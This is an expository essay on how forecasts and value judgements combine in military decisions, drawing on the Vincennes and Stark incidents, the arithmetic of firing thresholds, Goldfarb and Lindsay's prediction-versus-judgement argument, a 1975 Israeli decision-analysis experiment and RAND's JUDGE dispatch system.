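# Human responsibility for value judgements in military decisions, and what prediction can and cannot settle

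## Forecasts, values and responsibility in a military decision

A decision to use military force combines a forecast with a value judgement. The forecast covers present facts and future events, such as what an aircraft is, whether it will attack, and how an enemy government will react. The value judgement is about how much the possible outcomes matter, and therefore which mistakes and losses are acceptable. Armed forces have for decades used computers to help with forecasts. Soldiers, decision theorists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a machine could take over the value judgements too, and about who should answer for the result if it did.

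When a warship's radar picks up an aircraft that may be about to attack, the captain must decide whether to fire, and that decision involves a forecast, values and responsibility. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at such an aircraft, which turned out to be Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai. This wrongful strike killed some 290 people. The opposite error, a missed attack, had occurred in the same waters in May 1987, when the frigate USS Stark tracked an approaching Iraqi fighter without firing at it. Two missiles hit the Stark and killed 37 of her crew.

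The captain's choice consists of evidence, probability, payoff and action. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the evidence aboard the Vincennes. The aircraft had left an airfield used by both civil and military traffic, it was heading for the ship, it ignored warnings, and one momentary transponder signal matched a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. But it was inside a civil airway, and the ship's own radar data showed it climbing, although an operator kept reporting that it was descending. A crew uses evidence like this to judge how probable an attack is. The payoff is a number for how good or bad each outcome, here the destruction of an airliner or the loss of a ship, would be for the person or state deciding. The action is turning the firing key or leaving it alone.

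*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), by three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, divides a strike decision in much the same way, into alternatives, possible results, probabilities and value trade-offs. *Artificial intelligence in war* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes the same division between "prediction" and "judgment".

### The threshold for firing

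Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of a missed attack, on a common scale, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. A captain who fires pays W whenever the contact turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p)W. A captain who holds fire pays M whenever it turns out to be hostile, so the expected cost of holding is pM. Firing is the cheaper choice when

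(1 − p)W < pM

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M).

Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes the model of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating have equal expected utility. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to suspected ovarian cancer. They rate the harm of needless surgery at 5, of a missed cancer at 95, and of a cancer that doctors find and treat at 15, since some of those patients die or suffer badly anyway. Treating a real cancer therefore reduces the harm by 80, and the threshold for operating is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. In the warship case, M should likewise stand for how much firing reduces the expected harm, not for all the damage an attack could do, because shooting at a real attacker may fail or may widen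 a war.

Two leaders can receive the same forecast, p = 0.7, and make opposite decisions without either making a mistake in arithmetic. The first thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed attack (W = 9, M = 1), so her threshold is 0.9. She holds fire, because the expected loss is 2.7 from firing and 0.7 from holding. The second thinks the two mistakes are equally bad (W = M = 1), so his threshold is 0.5. He fires, because the expected loss is 0.3 from firing and 0.7 from holding. Over a hundred such contacts, he accepts thirty wrongful strikes in order to stop seventy attacks, and she makes the opposite choice.

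A better forecast could end the disagreement in practice. If new evidence raised p to 0.95, both would fire, and at 0.3 both would hold. They disagree only when p is between 0.5 and 0.9, so better sensors reduce the number of cases where the weights matter. But no amount of data about the aircraft can show whether nine to one or one to one is the right weighting. Wynants and colleagues make the equivalent point about medicine. They say that for a perfectly calibrated model (one whose 30% risks come true 30% of the time), the threshold depends only on how the errors are weighted, and a statistician cannot derive it from the data. Likewise, in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, the user has to supply the cost function as an extra input. Even certainty about the outcome does not remove the problem. DeWees and colleagues imagine a commander who is still torn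 despite knowing that a mission will succeed and that it will kill the pilot.

Rules that look neutral also contain weights. Choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest wrong classifications amounts to setting W equal to M, an assumption that Wynants and colleagues call rarely appropriate. The weights can also be worked out from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at a 5% risk, and so in effect counts an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same arithmetic, an officer who orders a crew to fire only above 90% counts a wrongful strike as nine times worse than a missed attack, whether or not anyone in the room thought of it that way.

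The formula applies only if all the losses fit on one scale and the decider wants the lowest expected loss. Someone who holds that knowingly risking an airliner is forbidden, whatever the gain, will not supply a finite W. The formula also leaves out waiting, which was an option on the Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He held fire past that mark because his crew detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, and he gave the order when it was about ten miles off. Waiting allows time to gather more evidence but reduces the chance of stopping a real attack.

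The two ships also show how hard it is to infer a threshold from what a crew did. Investigators found in 1987 that the Stark's tactical action officer gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, which means a low p (record later released by the U.S. Navy, 2018). An analysis that the U.S. Naval Institute published in May 1988 put more stress on the attitude of American forces in the Gulf, who saw Iraq as practically an ally and shooting down one of its aircraft as an error to avoid, which means a high W. Either would have kept the Stark from firing, so the fact that she held fire doesn't show which was responsible.

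The threshold for firing was probably low on the Vincennes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that as long as the contact remained possibly hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would an F-14. With a threshold that low, correcting one piece of evidence may not change the action. The reviewers disagreed about the importance of the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Crowe doubted that they decided the captain's action, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal.

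### What a leader values, and what is worth choosing

A leader model is any method that estimates what a particular leader values or will choose. What is worth choosing is a separate question. Suppose analysts study years of a leader's orders, conclude that she counts a wrongful strike as nine times worse than a missed attack, and predict that she will hold fire when the probability of an attack is 0.7. Their claim is factual, and her next order could refute it, but that order would not be evidence about whether nine to one is the right weighting, which is a question of value. She may be consistently too timid or too careless of her own crews.

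An example from DeWees and colleagues shows how much the factual question can settle. A commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss then scores 1,000, as does sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one of these results, the points misdescribe her preferences and she should change them. But this test cannot show whether she values her pilots' lives too little. The three officers accept that a rational procedure serves whatever values the decision-maker states and does not ensure that those values are right.

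Facts are still relevant to value judgements. Anyone who learns that an aircraft is carrying 290 passengers rather than a crew of two has reason to raise W. But concluding that the ship must therefore run a greater risk also requires a premise about how much strangers' lives are worth compared with those of one's own sailors, and radar cannot supply that premise. This distinction between facts and values holds even if values are more than taste and W has one correct value. People would still have to find that value by moral argument, which a record of what a leader has usually done cannot replace.

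The weight a leader gives a consideration is easily confused with the weight it ought to have, because both can be written as the same number. A model fitted to a leader's past orders may output a 9, and a moral philosopher may conclude that the weight ought to be 9.

### Who decides

Captain Rogers's decision to fire on Flight 655 depended partly on decisions made by others. The US government sent warships to escort tankers through the Gulf in 1987, knowing that the mission carried risks. After the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. These stressed that a captain need not wait for an enemy to fire first and that he had an unambiguous duty to protect his ship. In the formula's terms, Rogers's superiors had raised M relative to W months before the airliner took off. On the day, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who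 commanded the task force, agreed to Rogers's request to engage but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers then turned the key, relying on operators' reports of what the contact was and what it was doing.

Political leaders decide whether to deploy a force and what risks it should run, commanders turn those aims into rules and priorities, and the people in contact with the enemy apply the rules to a particular radar contact. The higher judgements narrow the lower ones but don't replace them, because no rule of engagement can specify in advance how odd an aircraft has to look. Even a junior operator chooses what to report. The sailor who wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending testified that he took "every open shot" on the internal circuit to keep his seniors informed. DeWees and colleagues hold that the steps of a decision are the same at every level, from a pilot's attack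 to high command, and that only the number of lives at stake changes. That seems right about the form of the choice, but a president weighing a war can list a much smaller share of the possible outcomes than a captain watching one aircraft.

### Machines that advise and machines that act

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military choice that a person formally makes. The Vincennes had an early one, Aegis, which combined radar, computers and displays. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately but could not tell what type of aircraft it was. Crowe wrote that this was still a matter for human judgement. Current systems do much more. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes software that merges intelligence reports, then nominates and ranks targets. American forces used one such product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the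 2026 war with Iran. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions".

An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Automated air defences are the closest older equivalent, since they complete engagements by themselves within narrow limits that people set beforehand. The Stark carried one, a radar-directed gun called Phalanx for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. According to the U.S. Naval Institute analysis, Phalanx might have countered both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned to give it a clear field of fire.

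Switching a weapon to automatic still involves a value judgement, but one made earlier and for a whole class of contacts at once. DeWees and colleagues favour making that judgement deliberately, with commanders writing their trade-offs into the system in advance so that it can run at machine speed.

Advice can also hide a judgement. If a screen shows the captain "0.7", he still has to apply his own threshold, but if it shows "hostile", somebody has already applied one for him, perhaps a programmer who never considered W and M. Wynants and colleagues object to risk labels in medicine partly because two patients with nearly the same risk can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive different treatment. The Vincennes's crew worked with such a label, since the airliner was designated "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14.

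### Four senses of responsibility

A driver's brakes fail without warning and he hits a pedestrian. He is causally responsible, because his driving helped bring about the injury. He is not morally responsible, if that means being a fitting target of blame, because he could not have known they would fail. He or his insurer may be legally responsible and owe damages. He is also accountable, because he has to explain himself to people who can impose consequences, even if they later clear him.

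Military cases pull these apart in the same way. The sailor who reported the descent may have helped to cause the shooting. Two medical officers put his error down to fatigue, stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", the mind's tendency to reject data that do not fit what it already expects, and that explanation weakens the case for blaming him. Crowe wrote that finding errors did not necessarily imply culpability. He also called Iran's actions the "proximate cause" of the disaster, because Iranian boats had started the gunfight and Iranian controllers had let an airliner take off into it, and he concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility. That conclusion goes from cause to blame rather quickly. The take-off was one cause among several, and so was the false report. (With machines, some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone should be responsible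 but no one fairly can be.)

People can be legally responsible for acts they did not perform. A colonel who hears that his soldiers are murdering prisoners and does nothing may be criminally liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. A government can also pay compensation without admitting fault. Time magazine reported in 1988 that the US administration wanted to compensate the relatives of those killed on Flight 655, although President Reagan had endorsed the shots as "justifiable defensive actions".

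Accountability depends on who investigates and what they can do with their findings. Rogers was a party to a formal inquiry and went unpunished. Crist gave Rogers's air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on information he had not checked, but the Secretary of Defense, on Crowe's advice, had it withdrawn. The decision to take no action against the crew surprised many naval officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The admiral who investigated the Stark had been harsher and recommended a court-martial for the ship's captain, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*.

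On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets and shot one down. Navy investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. They based that finding on the information he had at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Crowe had applied much the same test to Rogers but found that he had no other prudent course. It is fair to judge the decision rather than the result, since anyone who fires at a probability of 0.7 will be wrong three times in ten.

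But "reasonable" covers both whether the captain's estimate fitted the evidence and whether his threshold was defensible. Investigators can check the estimate against the ship's data tapes. They will mostly compare the threshold with rules that the captain's superiors wrote, so the inquiry does not examine how those superiors weighed W against M. Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, complained in 1988 that the country had put its ships in "a nearly impossible position". Crowe's review did defend the decision to send an Aegis cruiser into those waters, while noting that this policy had not been a focus of the investigation.

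## The view that forecasts cannot say what is worth fighting for

Captain Rogers's superiors decided how much risk his ship should run to avoid shooting down a harmless aircraft. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay expect people to keep making this kind of judgement. They set out this view in their 2020 essay and more fully in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they conclude that people will matter more in war as armies rely more on AI. Their argument is economic and doesn't depend on any moral objection to machines killing people.

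### Cheap forecasts and costly judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. These steps form a cycle because action changes the situation and produces new data. Many officers know nearly the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In the captain's case, the prediction was the probability p and the judgement was weighing W against M.

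Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper, and Goldfarb and Lindsay hold that this increases the need for judgement. Economists call two goods complements if people buy more of one when the price of the other falls, as with butter and bread, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think judgement complements prediction in this way. A headquarters that used to assess ten possible targets a day and can now assess a thousand must decide far more often what a strike would be worth. They cite guided weapons as a precedent. Armies once made up for inaccurate fire by firing more, and when guided munitions let them fire fewer shots, they needed more elaborate command staffs to decide where to aim.

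Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) model this idea mathematically in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Standard decision theory assumes that the decider knows the payoff of every action in every situation. In their model, the decider does not know the payoffs at first and has to spend time working them out. For example, a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

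The model has two possible situations and two actions. The safe action always pays S. The risky action pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, and before thinking about a situation the decider gives R a probability of v. Suppose a commander can hold her position, which is worth 7, or attack a town. The enemy's main force is equally likely to be inside the town or outside it. In either situation the attack may turn out, once she has weighed its aims against its likely losses, to be worth 10 or 0, and until she has done that weighing she thinks the two equally likely. So S = 7, R = 10, r = 0 and v = ½. If thinking costs her nothing, her average payoffs are:

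| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement | S = 7 | S = 7 |
| Full judgement | v²R + (1 − v²)S = 7.75 | vR + (1 − v)S = 8.5 |

Without judgement she expects 5 from attacking, wherever the enemy is, so she holds. A perfect forecast of the enemy's position doesn't change that, because she still doesn't know what an attack there would be worth. With judgement but no forecast, she attacks only when attacking is worth 10 in both situations, which happens a quarter of the time. With judgement and a forecast, she attacks whenever attacking is worth 10 in the situation she faces, which happens half the time. The forecast is therefore worth nothing to a commander who has not worked out her payoffs, and 0.75 to one who has.

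She also attacks twice as often. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb likewise conclude in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that prediction allows people to take riskier decisions. An army that buys better sensors may become more aggressive even though nobody in it cares any less about casualties.

The model supports Goldfarb and Lindsay only where judgement is fairly hard. If a commander can settle payoffs quickly, she can think through both situations in advance, and a forecast only saves her from thinking about one of them. Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgement are then substitutes, so improving one makes it less valuable to improve the other. If judgement is extremely slow, she gives up and takes the safe action, with or without a forecast. The model also doesn't show that the judgement has to be human. The economists assume that it does, writing that finding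 the payoffs is "not a prediction problem".

### Objectives, limits and the four kinds of task

Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining the utility function the "consummate act of judgment". For an army, this means specifying what it should achieve and must not do, including its rules of engagement. A government may order its army to retake a province by winter and forbid it to bomb the province's dams. A model might forecast that destroying one dam would end the campaign three weeks sooner and drown 400 villagers. The generals and the cabinet may well disagree about whether ending the campaign sooner justifies those deaths.

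In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay gives disagreement of this kind as one of his main reasons for doubting that AI's success in business will carry over to war. Firms get good results from AI when they agree on a goal and have plenty of records for it to learn from. In war, parts of a military organisation disagree about strategy, and political factions disagree about the war's purpose. A modeller trying to write a utility function for the state would first have to decide whose goals it should represent.

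How far machines can take over a task depends, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 essay, on how much relevant data there is and how hard the judgement is. They give a military example for each combination:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Defined judgement | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting error |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

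Peacetime bureaucracies keep good records and follow clear rules, so software can order spare parts for an army much as it drives trucks for the mining company Rio Tinto, an example that Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, highlights in its summary of the 2022 article. Targeting errors come from combining a clear goal with poor data. A weapon instructed to destroy enemy launchers, but trained on few pictures of them, may hit a lorry. In intelligence and planning, staffs have more reports than they can read and must work out which still matter after the mission changes. Software can draft plans for them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Strategy and command provide much less data to learn from. There is no large set of past invasions of the same country to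 study, and the people deciding whether to launch one may disagree about its purpose.

Tasks can move between categories, which the table doesn't show. Distributing shells is logistics that a clerk can handle while there are enough of them. When they run short, a general has to decide which brigade goes without.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that people keep their advantage in the hardest cases. When nobody can work out the best action, people fall back on a default, and a machine can follow a default as well as a person can. The economists therefore suggest that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than simpler ones. An army could program its weapons to hold fire in any situation its planners had not foreseen. That would automate the action, but somebody would still have to choose "hold fire" as the default.

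### Why an enemy would attack judgement

An army faces an enemy that is trying to confuse it, which a mining company's trucks rarely do, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that enemy to attack whatever the army depends on most. If forecasts are plentiful and clear judgement is scarce, that means attacking its judgement. For example, an enemy that can't hide its rocket launchers from image-recognition software can park them beside a hospital. The software may still find them, but the other side has to decide whether destroying them is worth the patients' lives, and its officers, voters and allies may quarrel over the answer.

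Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect disinformation, poisoned training data and campaigns to change what the public accepts as a legitimate use of force. Wars might then last longer and end less clearly, although many writers fear that AI will make them faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay present this as speculation, and they grant that enemies have always attacked political will. Poisoning the data is also an attack on prediction itself. Still, the argument explains why even perfect image recognition would not resolve an army's difficulty at the hospital.

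Junior soldiers would face more of these difficulties. If a case is too unusual for any rule written at headquarters, the corporal who sees the forecast has to decide what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that when judgement spreads this widely, "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

### The Israeli experiment of 1975

*An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes an attempt to give a government forecasts while leaving the value judgements to its leaders. Daniel Kahneman was then a professor of psychology in Jerusalem, and Zvi Lanir ran a new research centre in the Israeli foreign ministry. Israel had lost more than 2,300 soldiers in the war of 1973, after a catastrophic failure by its intelligence services. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was trying to negotiate an agreement between Israel and Egypt. He had passed on the CIA's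 view that failure would have dire consequences. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

Decision analysts of the time would have asked the leaders for utilities as well as probabilities, and expressed each option as a gamble with a known value. Kahneman admired this method, but he and Lanir thought it "completely unrealistic" to elicit formal utilities and trade-offs from people making strategic political and military decisions. They treated this as obvious and didn't argue for it at length, but the difficulty is easy to imagine. A minister would have to state how many soldiers' lives a supply of oil was worth, and colleagues or opponents might later hold him to the figure.

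So they listed events that leaders feared or hoped for, and asked experts only how likely each one was. They compared the result to an aircraft cockpit in which each dial shows the probability of one event, leaving the pilot to decide how much it matters. (The article names Golda Meir as the leader whom these worries kept awake, but Yitzhak Rabin had replaced her as prime minister in 1974.)

Lanir and Allon settled on five possible outcomes of the talks. The talks might succeed, or the United States might abandon them early without blaming anyone. In the other three outcomes, the talks would fail, and the Americans would attribute the failure to Egypt's demands on bilateral issues, to its demands on issues involving other Arab states, or to Israel's being too rigid. The team then chose 22 events, including all-out war with Syria, the loss of oil from Iran, expulsion from the United Nations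 and a formal agreement with Jordan. Each event had to be defined clearly enough that a clairvoyant could say for certain whether it would happen.

The nineteen participants were intelligence analysts from the ministry, academic experts, and ministry staff who were not working on the talks. In interviews averaging three hours, they estimated the probability of each event before the end of 1975 under the different outcomes. They arrived at each number by choosing between betting on the event and betting on a wheel of fortune. They also ranked seven events by how likely each was to happen first if the talks broke down.

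The experts thought that 12 of the 22 events did not depend on the talks at all. Seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, and three on how they failed. The most serious consequence of failure was a higher probability of war. Analysts with access to secret intelligence did not differ systematically from the other two groups.

When the ministry's director-general read how much a failure would raise the probability of war with Syria, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." Lanir and Kahneman call this shocking, because a tenth of the harm of all-out war is hardly a small matter. But whether he was wrong depends on a number that they had deliberately left out of the report. Let D be the harm of a war, and C the harm of the concessions that would keep the talks from failing. If failure adds ten percentage points to the probability of war, it adds 0.1D to the expected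 harm. Leaving the other events aside, the concessions are worth making when

0.1D > C, or D > 10C.

Of two officials who accept the same forecast, one who thinks a war would be five times as bad as the concessions should refuse them, and one who thinks it would be fifty times as bad should make them. If a new war killed as many Israeli soldiers as the last one, a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of war would mean about 230 deaths on average, leaving aside other harms. Calling that "small" would be callous, but it might be fair if the concessions were likely to lead to several thousand deaths in a later war. The director-general's remark doesn't show which comparison he had in mind, or whether he was making one.

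He may simply have distrusted the figure, and with good reason. The authors had always known that many of the probabilities were implausibly close to 50%. When they went back to the report three decades later, they also found that the experts had estimated only whether a failure of the talks would directly cause each event, which was an easier question than the one they faced. The experts saw that failure made war more likely, but not that it therefore also made the fall of the Jordanian or Saudi regime more likely, since a war would have destabilised both. If this is right, the report understated the danger of failure. Officials' probability judgements seem to be poor in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers some 2,000 national security officials, describes their intuitions as "overwhelmingly overconfident". Machines might well do better, but even a trustworthy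 10% would not have given the director-general a value for D.

Two readers in one ministry are weak evidence of how leaders in general use forecasts. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting" but said he had been helped by a few judgements he had not expected. The experiment doesn't show that leaders cannot state utilities, because Lanir and Kahneman never asked them to. By contrast, CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank publication, urges policymakers to develop systems for mapping outcomes to measures of utility.

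### Values inside the forecast

Lanir and Kahneman's cockpit assumes that experts can set the dials without making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had argued that this is impossible. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. People demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

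Labelling someone a combatant means accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. Suppose an intelligence system gives each of 100 men a probability of 0.8 of being a fighter, and that these estimates are accurate. If analysts label everyone above 0.75 a combatant, all 100 men get the label and about 20 of them are civilians. If the analysts require 0.9, nobody gets the label and about 80 fighters are missed. An officer who receives only the finished list cannot see the choice of threshold, just as a captain cannot see it from the label "hostile" on a screen.

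The natural remedy is to give the officer the probability and let him decide. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.8, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. This objection seems hasty, because software can output 0.8 without accepting anything, just as a thermometer can show 20 degrees. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her reason is practical, since these scientists have to communicate their results in some form and cannot do so without making value judgements.

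Values can also enter a trained classifier before it produces any output. The software learns from examples labelled by people, who had to decide what to call a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep. If they labelled every armed man a combatant, a score of 0.8 is an estimate of how likely they would be to give a man that label, and he may not be fighting anyone. Showing the officer the score instead of the label would not remove the effect of that choice.

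This makes the line between prediction and judgement less clear than Goldfarb and Lindsay's four steps suggest. Johnson (2022) expects the line between machine analysis and human decision to blur further in practice. Investigators can still check how many of the men on the list were fighters, so this doesn't make forecasts a matter of taste. Rudner wanted scientists to become precise about the value judgements in their work, because otherwise they would make them "unconsciously, haphazardly".

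### Could a machine predict the judgement too?

If software can learn its trainers' idea of a combatant from examples, perhaps it could learn a commander's whole scheme of values in the same way. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues wrote that no AI could yet infer a person's utility function, apart from some rudimentary experiments in closed environments, but they were describing the technology of the time. Lindsay's definition of prediction raises a further difficulty. He counts generating text as prediction because the software is filling in missing information. By that definition, software that writes out a ranking of the possible outcomes of a war is also predicting, yet such a ranking looks exactly like what he and Goldfarb call judgement.

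If cheap forecasts make judgement more valuable, anyone who can supply judgement cheaply stands to gain, which gives people a motive to automate it. Agrawal and colleagues expect that as forecasts lead people to make more judgements, programmers will have more judgements to study and may find some that they can hand over to machines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military uses of AI as already pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". When Lindsay talked to Georgia Tech about the 2022 article, he left open when people would automate judgement and whether some components of it could not be automated.

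Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a machine can apply a judgement that people can specify in advance. If someone can write down "if X, then Y", and there is enough data to recognise X, one human judgement can cover thousands of cases, as when a crew switches a gun to automatic. Power then tends to move towards the people at the top of the organisation who write the rules. The paper compares this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment that a developer can build into the software. Diabetes and depression don't, because patients' needs differ too much, so a doctor has to look at the forecast and decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that many decisions in war also need a person to judge each case.

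The computer scientist David Parnas gave a reason to doubt that anyone could even specify X. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against missiles. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys, though no one would know beforehand what either would look like and the enemy could change them at the time of the attack. Programmers often repaired military software in the field, but they would not have time to do so in a war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

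Nobody can state a complete rule for when a target justifies civilian deaths. This is a good objection to writing the rules down, but a weaker one to having a machine learn them from examples. Agrawal and colleagues themselves point out that people recognise faces without being able to explain how, and that machine learning solved the problem by matching names to pictures. So the lack of a complete rule does not prove that a machine couldn't imitate a good officer's sense of when a target justifies those deaths.

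A better reply is that software can learn from vast numbers of labelled faces but only a few wars, and somebody can check the name attached to a face by asking the person. There is no similar way to check whether an officer was right to risk 20 civilians in order to destroy a bridge. Testers can only compare software trained on his decisions with what he does next, and both his earlier and later decisions may be wrong.

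## The view that a commander's values can be measured and built into a machine

An officer's past decisions may be a poor guide to what he values, but he can also state his values directly. Miller, Kaplan and Edwards (1967) designed a command system around such statements in *JUDGE* (Judged Utility Decision Generator), written for the US Air Force at RAND, a research institute. Officers would put a number on the value of destroying each target, and a computer would decide how many aircraft to send.

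The problem was a shortage of aircraft. Ground troops radioed requests for air strikes to a control centre, and an officer who granted one at nine in the morning might have nothing left for a worse emergency at eleven. Each request was supposed to carry a priority number, but nearly every requester gave "1". Troops could also hear the radio traffic and stopped asking when they heard that no aircraft were free, so headquarters never learned of some of their needs. Miller and colleagues wanted troops to send more requests, and wanted trained officers to judge how much each was worth.

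### A dispatch worked by hand

Each request comes with a value v for destroying the target and a probability p that one aircraft will destroy it. The chance that x aircraft all fail is (1 − p)^x, so sending them has an expected value of

u(x) = v[1 − (1 − p)^x].

A second aircraft adds less than the first, because the first may already have done the job. Aircraft sent now are also unavailable for later requests. Let u(x) be the value of sending x aircraft now, and let W_n be the expected value of keeping all n remaining aircraft for later requests. The computer chooses the x that makes u(x) + W_(n−x) largest.

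Suppose two aircraft remain, each with an even chance of destroying any target. An officer values the present target at 80. One more request will arrive before dark, and its target is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. Keeping one aircraft for that request is worth 30 (the average of 50 and 10), and keeping both is worth 45 (the average of 75 and 15).

| Aircraft sent now | Expected value now | Value of aircraft kept | Total |
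|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The computer sends one of the two aircraft. With the same forecast, it would have sent neither if the officer had valued the target at 20, and both if he had valued it at 150.

In practice nobody knows how many requests will come. JUDGE treats them as arriving at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and works out W for every number of aircraft and every amount of time left. If t hours remain and h is a very short extra interval,

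W_n(t + h) = (1 − λh)W_n(t) + λh × E[max over x of {u(x) + W_(n−x)(t)}],

where E is the average over the requests that might come. Either no request arrives during the interval and nothing changes, or one arrives and the computer makes the best choice it can.

The rule still performed well when its forecasts were wrong. In simulations with 12 requests an hour, it scored 78.9 points when based on a forecast of 6, compared with 83.4 for a rule based on the correct forecast. As aircraft ran short, the rule required a target to be worth more before sending any. Miller and colleagues could not run the same test for mistaken valuations, because they had no correct valuations to compare them with.

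### The officers and the computer

The researchers first looked for the best way to ask people for values by testing three methods on used cars, which have known prices. Forty students estimated the prices. When they said how many times more or less a car was worth than a standard car, their typical error was about $1,800. When they said how many dollars more or less it was worth, the error was about $810, slightly better than when they estimated the price directly. The researchers therefore gave the Air Force officers a standard target too, a platoon of five enemy tanks attacking the leading allied troops. Destroying it counted as 100, and a worthless target counted as 0.

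Seventeen officers at an air base in New Mexico took part in the field study. All were forward air controllers or air liaison officers, who normally arranged air support for ground troops. The researchers described an imaginary war in Southeast Asia and then gave them target reports one at a time. The study used two situations, each covering two hours of battle, with 18 targets in the first and 22 in the second. The officers had 40 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) to use in each. Every officer went through both situations twice, once sending the aircraft himself and once only assigning values to the targets. A computer later worked out from those values what JUDGE would have sent.

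Miller and colleagues scored each set of dispatches by the expected value of the targets destroyed, using that officer's own valuations. A score of 0 matched the result of sending four aircraft to every target until the aircraft ran out, and a score of 1 matched that of a planner who knew every request in advance.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' own dispatches | 0.45 | 0.51 |
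| JUDGE | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

The range for JUDGE comes from two assumptions about how the valuations would be spread. One officer did slightly worse than the first-come, first-served rule in the first situation. One of the researchers, who knew the targets and scoring rules beforehand, also tried the task, and his dispatches scored much like the officers', so the arithmetic is evidently hard to do in one's head.

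### Whose values the machine should serve

The officers disagreed with one another. In the first situation, the average correlation between one officer's valuations and another's was about 0.41 in one group and 0.24 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Some officers also gave much higher valuations overall than others. For the same 18 targets, one officer's valuations averaged 46 and another's 124. Correlation ignores such differences in overall level, so the low correlations mean that the officers also disagreed about which targets mattered more.

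Agreement was higher in the second situation. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign of learning and expected training to increase agreement among officers. It might well do so, but officers can also agree because a staff college taught them all the same mistake.

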